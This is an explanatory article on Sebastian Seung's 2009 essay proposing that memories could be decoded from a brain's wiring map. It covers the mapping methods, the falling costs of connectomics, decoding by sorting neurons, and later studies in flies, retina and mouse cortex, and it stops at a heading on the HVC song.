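# Sebastian Seung's "Reading the Book of Memory" and the claim that memories are stored in neural wiring

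## The 2009 essay and its two ways of mapping connections

*Reading the Book of Memory*, published in the journal *Neuron* in April 2009, is an essay by the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung about how researchers might find out which neurons in a brain connect to which, and what they could learn from this. Seung took a doctorate in theoretical physics at Harvard before switching to neuroscience. He was a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he wrote the essay and moved to Princeton in 2014. Most of the essay is about testing models of neural circuits, but it also makes the bolder proposal that a computer might recover memories from a complete enough map of a brain's wiring.

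A neuron is a cell that sends and receives electrical signals. In the textbook mammalian neuron, bushy branches called dendrites collect signals from other neurons, and a single fibre called the axon, which can be very long, carries a signal away. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another, usually by releasing a chemical. A typical human neuron has thousands of connections. A connectome is the complete map of the connections between neurons in a brain or a piece of brain. Maps of pieces matter here because the memories Seung proposed to read in 2009 were in small regions.

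The idea that learning works by changing these connections is much older than any means of testing it. *Sebastian Seung's Quest to Map the Human Brain* (The New York Times Magazine, 2015) describes a version for lay readers in which neurons that fire together strengthen the connections between them. Each time a girl sees her dog, the same group of neurons fires and the connections within the group grow stronger. Later, part of the pattern is enough to bring back the rest. The memory persists in the connections even while the neurons are quiet. Seung described this idea as popular among neuroscientists but said it had been hard to test.

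His claim about memory is therefore conditional. If the theory is true, he wrote, a connectome is comparable to "a book in which memories are written", and the essay proposes a way to test the theory by trying to read one. Dense reconstruction, which means imaging one specimen with an electron microscope and tracing every neuron and synapse in it, would reveal the connections. Computation would then work out from the pattern of connections what each neuron does. Seung picked two memories to try this on: a zebra finch's song, in a brain area called HVC, and a rat's memory of a place, in the CA3 region of the hippocampus. He had a connectome of neither, and the only network he decoded in the essay was an artificial one of 50 neurons.

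The memory proposal depends on the rest of the argument, which concerns how theorists model wiring. To simulate a brain circuit, they have to assume something about which neurons connect. They judge the simulation a success if its activity resembles recordings from real neurons, so the assumption about wiring can go unchecked for decades. The assumption is usually a pairwise model, in which the chance that two neurons are connected depends only on some attribute of each. Seung calls such an attribute a cell label, and it can be the neuron's type, its location or what it responds to. For example, one rule based on type is that photoreceptors in the retina connect to horizontal cells. Some models of the visual cortex use a rule based on function, in which excitatory neurons connect to each other if they respond best to edges at similar angles. Testing either rule requires looking at real connections.

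### Why neither method had worked

Sparse reconstruction means labelling a few neurons in each of many specimens and finding which pairs are connected. It goes back to a stain that Camillo Golgi invented in the nineteenth century, which marks a small fraction of the neurons in a piece of tissue and leaves the others invisible. An axon can be less than 100 nanometres across, well under the wavelength of visible light (roughly 400 to 700 nanometres), so a light microscope can follow a neuron's branches only if the neurons around it are unstained. Santiago Ramón y Cajal traced neurons this way and inferred a connection wherever two of them touched. Seung defines a connection as a contact plus a synapse. Cajal could not see synapses, and neurons can touch without having one, so his method showed contacts but could not confirm connections.

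An electron microscope resolves the finest axons and shows synapses through signs such as vesicles, the tiny packets of chemical on the sending side, but mapping connections with it was laborious. Researchers had to cut the tissue into slices about 50 nanometres thick, photograph each slice, and follow every neuron from one photograph to the next. An axon running nearly parallel to the cut could be impossible to follow. The only nervous system mapped completely this way was that of *C. elegans*, a worm a millimetre long with about 300 neurons and 7,000 synapses. The biologist John White and his colleagues published its wiring in 1986, after more than a decade of work that included marking up photographic prints with pens. According to The New York Times Magazine, Seung estimated when he entered the field that one person would need about a million years to trace a cubic millimetre of human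 cortex.

By 2009 Seung thought both defects were being overcome. Biologists could now make chosen types of neuron fluoresce, put fluorescent markers on synapses, and use a modified rabies virus that spreads from a neuron to the cells that feed into it. He cautioned that the virus might fail to cross some synapses or might leak between neurons that share none. For dense mapping, Winfried Denk in Heidelberg had built a microscope with the cutting blade inside it. The machine images the exposed face of the tissue block, shaves off a layer and images the new face, so nobody has to handle slices. It resolves detail finer than 30 nanometres in the direction of the cut. Software that displayed the images and organised people's annotations had already made tracing about ten times faster in a project on the male worm. For anything much larger, Seung was counting on machine learning, in which a program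 would learn to trace neurons from examples that human experts had traced.

Seung was not a neutral observer. He lost faith in purely theoretical work in 2005 because no one could check the theories against real wiring, and he spent part of January 2006 in Germany learning image analysis from Denk.

### Sparse against dense

Despite that stake, he expected sparse reconstruction to yield more findings in the short run, because dense reconstruction was still so slow. A pairwise model describes pairs of neurons, so researchers can test it with one connected pair per animal if they use enough animals. Sparse methods also let researchers establish the wiring first and then decide which activity to measure. Electron microscopy works on dead tissue, so they have to record any activity beforehand, when they don't yet know which cells will turn out to be interesting.

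The case for dense reconstruction rested largely on the hope that its cost would fall. The price of DNA sequencing had fallen exponentially for three decades, at a rate similar to Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power, and Seung hoped that connectomics would do the same "if neuroscience is fortunate". He saw less room for sparse methods to improve, since each specimen yields so little information that many must always be processed. Rare cell types are especially hard to study this way. By the estimates Seung cited, the mammalian retina has 50 to 60 types of neuron, and over two dozen of them belong to one class, the amacrine cells, whose connections were mostly unknown. A random sample might have to be enormous to include the partners of a rare type, and a stain that never labels a type cannot reveal its connections. A single densely reconstructed retina would provide both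 the catalogue of cells and the list of connected pairs.

Then there are rules that involve more than two neurons. Suppose the chance that A connects to B depends on whether some third neuron C connects to both, even after one knows everything relevant about A and B individually. No collection of isolated pairs can reveal this. A sparse experiment would have to catch all three cells in the same specimen, then four or five for more complicated rules, and the difficulty climbs quickly. A connectome already contains every such group. It also lets people look around without a hypothesis, and experience has borne Seung out on that. At Janelia, a research campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, biologists began by tracing only the neurons relevant to their own work in electron microscope images of the fly brain. As Janelia's *Sparse is Not Enough* recounts, they soon wanted thousands more.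 ("Sparse" in that title means selective tracing within a dense image, which is not how Seung used the word.)

### What happened to the cost

The fruit fly was the first serious test of the forecast. Gerry Rubin, then Janelia's director, told The New York Times Magazine that his team hoped to have a fully traced fly brain within a decade, and that if ten years were not enough there was "no prayer for the field". The map came out in October 2024, a few months before the decade was up, though it came from a consortium centred on Princeton and Cambridge. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024), with Seung as one of its senior authors, mapped 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them. The consortium worked from 21 million images that Davi Bock's lab had taken at Janelia (The Transmitter, *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome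 technology*, 2026).

Software made the first tracing and people corrected it, a step known as proofreading, which took about 33 person-years. That works out at roughly half an hour per neuron. The worm had needed something like two weeks per neuron. The figures are not strictly comparable, since the first leaves out the engineers who wrote the software and the second is calendar time for a whole team, but no plausible correction closes a gap that wide. In the fifteen years after the essay the largest complete brain map grew more than 400-fold, which is a doubling about every 20 months and close to the pace of Moore's Law. (Start the clock in 1986, when the worm map appeared, and the doubling time is over four years.)

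The map of the fly brain is "complete" only with some qualifications. The software detected about 130 million synapses, but Dorkenwald and colleagues could attach only 44.7 per cent of the receiving ends to a proofread neuron. The rest are on small detached branches. The map also leaves out electrical synapses, which the images are too coarse to show. For most analyses, they ignore connections with fewer than five synapses because these are less reliable. The map is still useful for studying the layout of the fly's visual system, but these limits might matter more for reading memories, if weak connections hold part of what the animal has learned.

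Since then, the number of neurons mapped has grown more slowly. Januszewski and Jain announced a map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections in *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026). It is the largest brain map so far by neuron count, about a fifth larger than the one from 2024. Verifying and annotating a fly map still takes years of human effort.

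Mammal brains are much harder to map. In April 2025 a large collaboration published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with half a billion connections. According to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*, it took more than 150 scientists over seven years. A whole mouse brain is about 500 times larger. Wellcome's *Scaling connectomics* estimated that proofreading a map of one would take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* gives Wellcome's 2023 cost estimate as $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading.

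People are working hard to lower that second number. Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Autoproof*, trained a program on corrections that human proofreaders had already made. On the male fly, it delivered 90 per cent of the value of a guided proofreading workflow for a fifth of the cost. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), experts expect proofreading mouse pyramidal neurons, which are among the difficult cases, to cost less than $100 per neuron in the near future, and perhaps $80. At $100 each, proofreading the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would cost $7 billion, the bottom of Wellcome's range. Many neurons are simpler than pyramidal cells and should cost less, but the total gives an idea of how far prices still have to fall.

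Schons nevertheless thinks a whole mouse brain could now be mapped in about five years for $100 million, and Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, suggest a cost nearer $30 million. That is about $1.40 and 40 cents per neuron, including imaging. Both forecasts rely on a method that Seung's comparison did not cover. A swellable polymer enlarges the tissue about twentyfold, which makes a 100-nanometre axon about two micrometres wide, large enough for an ordinary light microscope to resolve. Protein "barcodes" give neighbouring neurons different colours. If this works at scale, light microscopes will no longer be limited to sparse labelling, as they were in 2009. But the forecasters advocate this approach, and nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain by any method.

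The projects under way are more modest. Under NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS* (2024) grant, a centre led from Harvard plans to image ten cubic millimetres, a fiftieth of a mouse brain, and map the hippocampal formation, the part of the brain that contains CA3. The New York Times (2025) reported that Congress cut the US programme behind the mouse work by 40 per cent in 2024, and that a further 20 per cent cut followed in March 2025. Bock, whose images made the fly map possible, has turned to smaller comparative projects for researchers who lack the equipment. The DNA analogy has held up well for flies, but for mammals the exponential fall in cost that Seung hoped for is still mostly a projection.

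Seung has left the mapping to others. His group had applied neural networks to electron microscope images since 2007, but Seung Lab's *Welcome to the Connectomic Era* announces that the group has ended that effort. Zetta AI, a company founded by his former student Thomas Macrina, is taking over the work. The lab now concentrates on interpreting connectomes and has already used the fly map to identify a circuit for seeing shapes. Finding a memory in a wiring map is a different kind of interpretation, and Seung described a procedure for it in 2009.

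## How a memory could be decoded from wiring alone

Seung's procedure starts from the pairwise model, which he writes as

$$\Pr[C_{ij}=1]=F(l_i,l_j)$$

$C_{ij}$ is 1 if neuron $j$ connects to neuron $i$, the receiving neuron, and 0 if it does not. The function $F$ converts the two neurons' cell labels, $l_i$ and $l_j$, into the probability of that connection. It is a probability because biological wiring is sloppy. Once both labels are known, the rest of the network gives no further information about whether the two neurons connect.

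Seung thought a dense map would let researchers test such a rule even if nobody had measured the labels, by inferring them from the connections. This is called hidden-variable inference. He imagines eight neurons in a line, each connecting to the next three, with their positions as the labels. That makes 18 connections out of 56 possible ones, so someone who doesn't know the positions of two neurons should put the chance that the first connects to the second at 18/56, or about 32 per cent. If a third neuron connects to both, they must both lie within the three places after it, so they are at most two places apart and one must connect to the other. The chance that the first connects to the second rises to a half. The third neuron doesn't affect that link, but its connections narrow down where the other two can be. A dense map contains many such clues, and a computer would look for the labels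 that best fit all of them at once.

Researchers have since done this with real connectomes, with cell type as the label. Jonas and Kording (2015), in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics*, ran a program for eight hours on a map of 950 cells from a mouse retina. It sorted the cells into groups that closely matched the anatomists' own classes. Besides wiring, it used the positions of the cells and the depths of their synapses. The program did poorly on simulated networks whose labels varied continuously, as do the labels in Seung's two memory examples, a moment in a song and a location in a room.

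Some continuous labels can be inferred from wiring. *How the fly holds a single goal* (2026) assigns a preferred compass bearing to each of 85 neurons in the fly brain based on the pattern of their connections. However, those neurons sit in orderly columns, so their bearings can also be inferred from their positions. Seung wanted to decode neurons whose positions don't indicate their labels.

### Sorting the neurons of a song

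A zebra finch sings one highly stereotyped song, made of repetitions of a motif that lasts between half a second and a second. The HVC neurons most important for producing it send their axons to another area, called RA. Each fires a single burst per motif, and the timing of that burst relative to the song varies by less than a millisecond. Together, the bursts cover the whole motif. A neuron's position in HVC appears to be unrelated to when it fires, so an image showing only where the neurons are would not reveal their firing order.

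One explanation for this precision is a synaptic chain, in which each neuron excites those that fire just after it, like falling dominoes. (Seung had co-written a version of this model in 2007.) The cell label is then the neuron's firing time $t$, and the chance of a connection depends only on the difference between two times:

$$\Pr[C_{ij}=1]=f(t_i-t_j)$$

The function $f$ is large only when the difference is small and positive, that is, when neuron $i$ fires shortly after neuron $j$. To recover unknown firing times, a computer has to arrange the scrambled neurons along a line so that connections are short and point forward. If it finds such an arrangement, HVC contains a chain, and each neuron's place in the line predicts when it fires.

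The search could also find nothing. Psychologists largely stopped using chains to explain how people produce sequences after Karl Lashley criticized the idea in 1951, and Seung describes rival models. In one, input from outside the network sets the order. Some neurons receive stronger input than others, and the most strongly driven group fires first and suppresses the rest. When that group fatigues, the next one takes over. The local excitatory connections in such a network would not contain the sequence.

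To do the sorting, Seung borrowed a method from graph drawing, the branch of computer science concerned with laying out networks as pictures. It looks for the times that minimise the cost

$$Q=\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,(t_i-t_j-1)^2$$

Pairs of neurons with no connection add nothing, because their $C_{ij}$ is 0. A connection adds nothing if the receiving neuron comes exactly one step after the sender, and otherwise adds half the square of the discrepancy. Setting the derivatives of $Q$ to zero gives a set of linear equations:

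$$Lt=d_{\text{in}}-d_{\text{out}}$$

Here $t$ is the list of unknown times, $d_{\text{in}}$ lists how many connections each neuron receives, and $d_{\text{out}}$ lists how many it sends. $L$ is a table built from the wiring map and known as the graph Laplacian. Its diagonal entry for a neuron is the neuron's total number of connections, incoming plus outgoing. The entry for two different neurons is minus the number of connections between them. Rearranged for a single neuron, the equation is easier to read:

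$$t_i=\text{average time of its partners}+\frac{\text{inputs}-\text{outputs}}{\text{inputs}+\text{outputs}}$$

A neuron with equal numbers of inputs and outputs is placed at the average time of its partners, with a partner connected in both directions counted twice. A neuron that only sends connections is placed one step before that average, and one that only receives them is placed one step after it. Only the differences between times matter, so one neuron's time can be set to zero.

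In a chain of three neurons wired A→B→C, A only sends, so $t_A=t_B-1$. B has one input and one output, so its time is midway between those of A and C. C only receives, so $t_C=t_B+1$. If A's time is set to 0, the three times are 0, 1 and 2, and the cost function is zero.

If C also connects back to A, every neuron has one input and one output, so each neuron's time must be the average of the other two. This is possible only if all three times are equal, which erases the order. Keeping the times at 0, 1 and 2 would give a total error of 4.5, all from the new connection, which misses its target by three steps. With equal times, each of the three connections misses by one step, and the total is 1.5. Equal times are reasonable for a closed ring, which has no first neuron, but the same arithmetic applies to a real chain with a few stray backward connections. Because the errors are squared, a long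 backward connection adds a large error, and the solution with the lowest total compresses the true sequence to shorten that connection.

### How well the sorting works

Seung tried the method on a simulated chain of 50 neurons, each connected to the next five. He then added wrong connections, giving each remaining ordered pair of neurons a 1 per cent chance of one. The network therefore had 235 correct connections and about 22 wrong ones. After he scrambled the neurons, the method recovered an order somewhat worse than the original but still good enough to reveal the chain, with most connections running a few places forward. It found no good order in a network with the same number of connections placed at random.

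Only the order of the neurons is meaningful in these results, not the distance between them. The equations pull links that span up to five places towards a length of one, so neighbouring neurons in a clean chain of this design end up about 0.27 of a step apart. The method also failed when wrong connections became more frequent, though Seung did not report how many it took. He had generated the data with the same rule he was looking for, so the simulation shows that sorting can find a chain but not whether HVC contains one. Missing data would make the task harder, because if the map omits too many of the true links, the wrong ones hide the rest. *EM connectomics reveals axonal target variation in a sequence-generating network* later estimated that HVC's connections might be dense enough to support a chain.

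Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle. In *A physical model for efficient ranking in networks*, De Bacco, Larremore and Moore (2017) use the same cost function to rank animals, universities and sports teams, treating each link as a spring with a natural length of one. Their program handles networks of millions of nodes in seconds. They also prove that its answer approaches the statistically most likely ranking when the hierarchy is strong, meaning few links run against it. That fits the failure Seung saw with sloppier chains.

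He expected better results from maximising the likelihood of the whole map:

$$\log P(C\mid l)=\sum_{i,j}\big[C_{ij}\log F(l_i,l_j)+(1-C_{ij})\log(1-F(l_i,l_j))\big]$$

This sum measures how well a proposed set of labels predicts each connection and each absence of one. Absences are useful evidence because two neurons that supposedly fire in close succession should be connected. A model that allows for 1 per cent of stray links also penalizes every stray link equally, however far it jumps, which removes the squeezing problem. But the search can settle on a mediocre answer with no sign that a better one exists.

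Real wiring contains conflicts like the one that made the three-neuron example fail. Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, applied the one-step rule to the worm, which placed sensory neurons towards the top and motor neurons towards the bottom. Some neurons belonged in two places at once, because two routes of different lengths led to them. The paper calls this "frustration", and its layout is the best compromise.

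FlyWire's *Feedforward Sort with Minimum Feedback*, a contest run from Princeton in 2024, took a similar approach to the fly brain. It invited people to order the brain's neurons so that as much connection weight as possible pointed forward. The best entries reach 85 per cent, against 69 per cent for the organisers' benchmark. Vahidi (2025) explains in *Feedforward Ordering in Neural Connectomes via Feedback Arc Minimization* that finding the best possible order is NP-hard, so in practice contestants have to rely on shortcuts. The score is weaker evidence of sequence than it looks. Any network can reach 50 per cent, because an order that does worse can be reversed, and the contest allowed forward connections of any length, whereas a chain needs short ones. The organisers wanted to find the direction of information flow through the brain and did not claim to be reading memories.

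### From firing order to sound

Seung says that sorting the neurons of a real HVC would be a kind of "mind-reading" if later recordings confirmed the predicted order, because the bird learned its song from an adult tutor and recalls it through that order of firing. That seems fair for the sequence of firing, though the sorting would not reveal what the song sounds like.

The bursts in HVC drive neurons in RA, which drive the motor neurons that control the voice. A chain specifies the order in which groups of neurons fire, but not which note each group helps to produce, so what Seung proposed to read from HVC is closer to the song's timing than to its content. If the model is right, two finches with different songs of the same length could have chains that look identical on a map. The difference would lie in the connections from HVC to RA and onward, so a decoder would also need those connections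 and a working model of how the bird's muscles shape sound.

### Place memories in CA3

A rat's memory of a place would be harder to decode. Many neurons in the hippocampus each fire when the rat is in a particular location, called the neuron's place field. Together the place fields cover the environment like a map. When the rat enters a new environment, the neurons take on new place fields that seem unrelated to the old ones, which suggests that the hippocampus stores several maps in the same cells.

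The theory Seung adopts for CA3 puts these maps in synaptic strengths. Neurons with nearby place fields tend to fire together, so learning strengthens the synapses between them. In symbols,

$$W_{ij}\propto C_{ij}\sum_{m=1}^{P}K\big(|x_i^m-x_j^m|\big)$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, and $x_i^m$ is the location of neuron $i$'s place field in map $m$. The function $K$ decreases with the distance between two place fields, and the sum runs over all $P$ stored maps. In the model, $C_{ij}$, which indicates whether the connection exists, is random and is never changed by learning. On this theory, a map of CA3 that recorded only which neurons are connected would contain no memories.

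With one stored map, decoding is again a layout problem. The computer places the neurons on a plane so that strongly connected neurons are close together, and their positions are the predicted place fields. Connections have no forward direction here, so the layout depends only on distances, which don't change when the plane is rotated or flipped. The decoded map's orientation would therefore be unknown, and the map might be a mirror image. Seung suggested making the problem easier by raising a rat in a single environment.

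With several maps, each synaptic strength is a sum of contributions that the computer has to separate. Two neurons may have a strong connection because their place fields are close in one map or moderately close in several. Seung framed the problem as finding the place fields in every map, plus an overall scale, that best reproduce the measured strengths. He left the solution to future research.

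The nearest thing to an answer is a study of simpler memories. In *Bayesian reconstruction of memories stored in neural networks from their connectivity* (2023), Goldt, Krzakala and colleagues simulated networks that store fixed patterns of active and inactive neurons, then tried to recover the patterns from noisy connection strengths. With 1,000 neurons, they succeeded in all twenty attempts when the network stored 25 patterns, in fewer than half at 34, and in none at 36. The classic network they based theirs on can hold about 140 patterns at that size, so a network may be able to use many more memories than this method can read. The gap widens in larger networks, because storage grows in proportion to the number of neurons, while the number of readable patterns grew only as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. Goldt and colleagues also gave their program the learning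 rule and the number of patterns, neither of which anyone would know for certain in a rat.

They found a further difficulty when few neurons take part in each memory, as seems to be the case in the hippocampus, where estimates put the share at around 1 per cent. Over a range of noise levels, the connections can then still hold a trace of the pattern that no known efficient method can extract. A memory's age also affects how well it can be decoded. *Theta-modulation drives the emergence of connectivity patterns underlying replay* simulated a network in which a virtual animal explored thirty tracks in turn, and the traces in the network's synapses faded roughly exponentially from the newest track to the oldest. A decoder might therefore recover the last few places a rat had lived in but little from before that.

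### Weak links and invented labels

Seung raised two objections to his own proposal. The first is that a connectome may not distinguish strong connections from weak ones. If a chain of strong connections were buried among many weak backward ones, it would still control the firing, but sorting neurons by their connections without accounting for strength would miss it. Researchers might then wrongly conclude that HVC has no chain. Seung replied that the images also contain clues to strength, because stronger connections tend to have larger synapses and more of them.

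The evidence for those clues is mixed. *Glutamatergic Dysfunction and Synaptic Ultrastructural Alterations in Schizophrenia and Autism Spectrum Disorder* reviews work in which synapse size correlates with the size of the electrical response, but also notes that synapses change size spontaneously. Counting synapses looks less reliable. In recordings from rat cortex cited in *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers*, responses varied twentyfold between pairs of neurons and correlated only weakly with the number of synapses. For HVC, a rough division into strong and weak connections might be enough. Errors in estimating strength would matter more for CA3, where the memory is stored entirely in the connection strengths.

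Seung also worried about overfitting. Researchers who are free to invent labels can fit a pairwise model to any wiring by giving every neuron its own label and letting $F$ list which labels connect. Biologists describe the worm in much this way, with a name for each neuron and the wiring diagram as the rule. Such a model doesn't explain anything, even though it fits perfectly. A chain is much more constrained, since 50 firing times have to account for 2,450 possible connections, but a flexible enough program could still find order in noise.

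His remedy was to fit the labels using some pairs of neurons and then test whether they predict the connections between other pairs. Jonas and Kording did this with the retina, hiding a tenth of the possible connections at a time, and their model predicted the hidden connections better than simpler models did. The test guards against finding patterns that aren't there, but it can't show what a pattern means. When Jonas and Kording simulated cells that connect mainly to their neighbours, a program that ignored distance split them into many small local clusters and treated each as a cell type. Labels recovered from HVC could likewise predict hidden connections well but reflect something other than firing time.

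Only recordings of activity can settle that, and Seung expected even a few to help, because the connectome could be used to extend them to unrecorded neurons. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* cites theoretical work with a similar conclusion, that one wiring diagram is often compatible with many patterns of activity and that recording a small subset of the neurons can decide between them. If the layout of a single map were accurate, three neurons whose known place fields do not lie on a line would be enough to show which way was north and whether the map was a mirror image.

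## What later maps and recordings have shown

On 10 March 2011 *Nature* published two studies in which researchers recorded the activity of neurons and then mapped the connections of the same cells with an electron microscope, a combination known as functional connectomics. Seung wrote an accompanying commentary, *Neuroscience: Towards functional connectomics* (2011). One of the studies was by Denk and two colleagues. All three had written a 2007 paper on image analysis with Seung, and they thanked him for comments on the 2011 manuscript.

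In 2009 Seung proposed inferring what neurons do from their wiring, which assumes that neurons follow wiring rules based on function. The 2011 studies could test whether real neurons follow such rules, but not whether the inference works, because they began with recordings.

### A wiring rule in the retina

Ganglion cells carry the eye's signals to the brain. Some fire strongly when an object moves in one direction and barely respond when it moves in the opposite direction. Much of the difference comes from starburst amacrine cells, which inhibit the ganglion cell more when the object moves in the opposite direction. A starburst cell's branches point in every direction, and each responds best to motion outwards along it. Earlier recordings had shown that the inhibition was stronger from one side, but not whether the ganglion cell received more synapses from that side or only stronger ones.

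To find out, Briggman, Helmstaedter and Denk filled a mouse retina with a dye whose brightness changes when a neuron is active (*Wiring specificity in the direction-selectivity circuit of the retina*, 2011). They projected bars moving in eight directions onto the retina and measured the responses of 634 cells, including 25 ganglion cells of the type they wanted. Then they fixed the tissue, used Denk's microscope to image a block measuring 350 by 300 by 60 micrometres, and found the same cells in the images by matching the pattern of blood vessels. They traced the branches of six of the 25 ganglion cells and of 24 starburst cells connected to them.

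The traced starburst and ganglion branches came within 1.5 micrometres of each other at 9,260 places. They touched at 3,481 of these, and only 831 of the touches looked like synapses. So three in four contacts were not connections, but anyone using Cajal's method would have counted them all as connections. Briggman and colleagues had to judge synapses by shape, because their stain left the insides of the cells blank. As a check, they inspected 43 contacts of the same shape in a second, conventionally stained retina, and all 43 had the internal features of a synapse.

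On average, the starburst branch at a synapse pointed 165 degrees away from the ganglion cell's preferred direction, nearly opposite to it. Starburst cells on the side from which motion opposite to the preferred direction arrives made 524 synapses, while those on the other side made 41. For example, a ganglion cell that prefers eastward motion gets most of its starburst synapses from branches pointing west. Westward motion excites those branches, which then suppress the cell. Eastward motion excites branches pointing east, but few of those connect to the cell. The difference in inhibition therefore comes at least partly from the number of synapses, whether or not their strengths also differ.

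This rule is finer than Seung's pairwise model, which gives each neuron one label. Briggman and colleagues looked at starburst cells to the side of a ganglion cell and found that the direction of a branch mattered even after they allowed for the positions of the two cells. Three quarters of the synapses were on branches angled towards the wrong-way direction, although contacts overall showed no such bias. Different branches of one starburst cell can therefore connect differently to the same neighbour, so a model of this circuit needs labels for branches as well as for cells.

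*Connectomics in the retina*, a post on the neuroscience blog xcorr, praised the study but called it "a lot of work for a pretty straightforward result". The second retina suggests that the same kind of work could reveal more. Nobody had recorded its cells, and a ganglion cell's shape does not reveal its preferred direction. But the starburst branches feeding each cell again mostly pointed one way, so one could predict from the first retina that the cell prefers the opposite direction. Briggman and colleagues did not test such predictions, but Seung had this sort of gain in mind in 2009 when he wrote that dense wiring data could "amplify the utility of sparse information about activity".

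In the other study, *Network anatomy and in vivo physiology of visual cortical neurons*, Bock, Lee and colleagues (2011) recorded which edge angles neurons in a mouse's visual cortex responded to most strongly. They then traced the connections of 10 of the roughly 100 neurons they had characterised (Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, 2011). Inhibitory neurons received input from excitatory neurons with a broad range of preferred angles, though the data could not exclude weak biases.

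### How much a few recordings add

A connectome leaves out the properties of individual neurons, and these can change what a circuit does. The simplest example is a single neuron that excites itself. In a standard simplified model, its activity $x$ changes over time as

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-x+\tanh(gx)$$

The first term makes the activity decay, and the second feeds it back through the neuron's connection to itself. The gain $g$ sets how sharply the neuron responds to its input. Any activity dies away if $g$ is below 1, but a brief input can leave the neuron active indefinitely if $g$ is above 1. Two neurons with identical wiring diagrams can therefore differ in whether they hold a trace of past input.

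Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how far recordings can make up for not knowing the properties of individual neurons. In each pair of simulated networks, a "teacher" stood for a real brain circuit, and a "student" had the teacher's connections but not its neurons' gains and other properties. They adjusted the student until some of its neurons matched simulated recordings from the same neurons in the teacher, then checked whether the rest matched too.

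*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2024), a preprint on the same theory, found that wiring alone was often not enough to predict a network's activity. Many student networks with the right connections could perform the teacher's task with different internal activity. But recordings from a small number of neurons let the student predict the unrecorded ones well above chance, which the same recordings did not do without the connectome. Two of the test networks used real fly wiring, one from a movement circuit in the larva and the other from the circuit that tracks the adult's heading. These results are good support for Seung's remark about amplification, but not for his stronger suggestion that a map could be useful without any recordings.

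The number of recordings needed depends on the dimensionality of the activity, roughly the number of independent patterns it takes to describe what all the neurons are doing, rather than on the number of neurons. A large network that does something simple may therefore need few recordings. A fly's heading, for example, is a single angle, so a few patterns can describe much of the activity that represents it. HVC would probably need more. If its neurons burst in turn over half a second to a second, and each burst lasts about ten milliseconds, describing the sequence would take roughly 50 to 100 patterns. By this rough estimate, an experimenter might need to record dozens of neurons or more, which is still a small share of HVC. The theory also indicates which neurons would be most useful to record.

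These tests were easier than working from a real map, because the student had the teacher's exact connections and ran on the same equations. According to the review *Connectomes*, modellers using a real map have to infer whether each connection excites or inhibits from its predicted chemical transmitter, and its strength from the number of synapses. The brain's state also matters, because chemicals circulating in it can change how the same circuit behaves.

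Errors in the neuron properties that a wiring diagram leaves out can mislead researchers about learning in particular. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) compares models of the fly's mushroom body, a centre for learning, with measured and scrambled wiring. The measured wiring did better when the modellers tuned the neurons' properties to suit it and when they tuned each version separately, but worse under a third procedure. With the mix of cell subtypes that imaging implies, the model with the real wiring could not learn at all. Flies do learn, so something in that model must be wrong, but the wiring diagram doesn't show what it is.

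Some features depend less on such choices. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) simulates a fly larva's brain without fitting any parameters. Almost any network with the same number and strength of connections per neuron produced the same overall size of response, but the exact wiring determined where a signal went and which neurons dominated the activity. Those last two properties would matter more for decoding memories, so the result is mildly encouraging.

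The best predictions so far come from the fly's visual system. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) trained a network with the fly's wiring to detect motion, which filled in the properties that the wiring map leaves unknown. According to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, such networks accurately predict neural responses across dozens of experimental conditions. Seung's *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (2024) uses the map to predict that six types of fly neuron signal the orientation of what the fly sees. These visual circuits are inborn, however, and contain no memory to read. The success of Lappalainen and colleagues also doesn't transfer easily to memory, because they could guess what the circuit was for, while someone decoding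 a memory would still be trying to find out what the animal had learned.

### The cubic millimetre

In 2012 Seung told the science writer Carl Zimmer that connectomics had to pass a critical scale to be valuable, and that he suspected this was about a cubic millimetre. Zimmer (2012) wrote that this volume contains a hundred thousand neurons and about a billion connections. If groups of neurons that fire together store memories, Seung hoped to see those groups in a map of that size.

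In April 2025, a project called MICrONS published a map of mouse visual cortex. Before imaging the tissue with electron microscopy, researchers recorded its neurons' activity while the mouse watched videos. The data include nearly 12,000 excitatory neurons with both recorded activity and a place in the map, compared with ten in the earlier study by Bock and colleagues. Clay Reid, who led that study, predicted in 2011 that researchers would record thousands of neurons and trace tens of thousands of connections between them within ten years, but it took nearly fourteen.

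Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used these data to test whether like connects to like. Neurons with similar responses did connect more often, even across cortical layers and between visual areas. What the neurons responded to mattered even after accounting for how close their branches were. The neurons receiving input from a given cell also resembled one another more than a pairwise rule predicts. Seung said only a dense map could reveal this kind of group effect, and it means that his simplest model of connection misses part of the structure in real cortex.

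The groups could be the memories Seung was looking for if learning wired them together. But a developing brain might also connect similar neurons before the animal has learned anything, and the map can't show which happened because it records the wiring at only one moment. Researchers also didn't know of a specific memory in this mouse to look for. The two tests in Seung's essay avoid that problem because they involve a known song and known places.

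### The song in HVC

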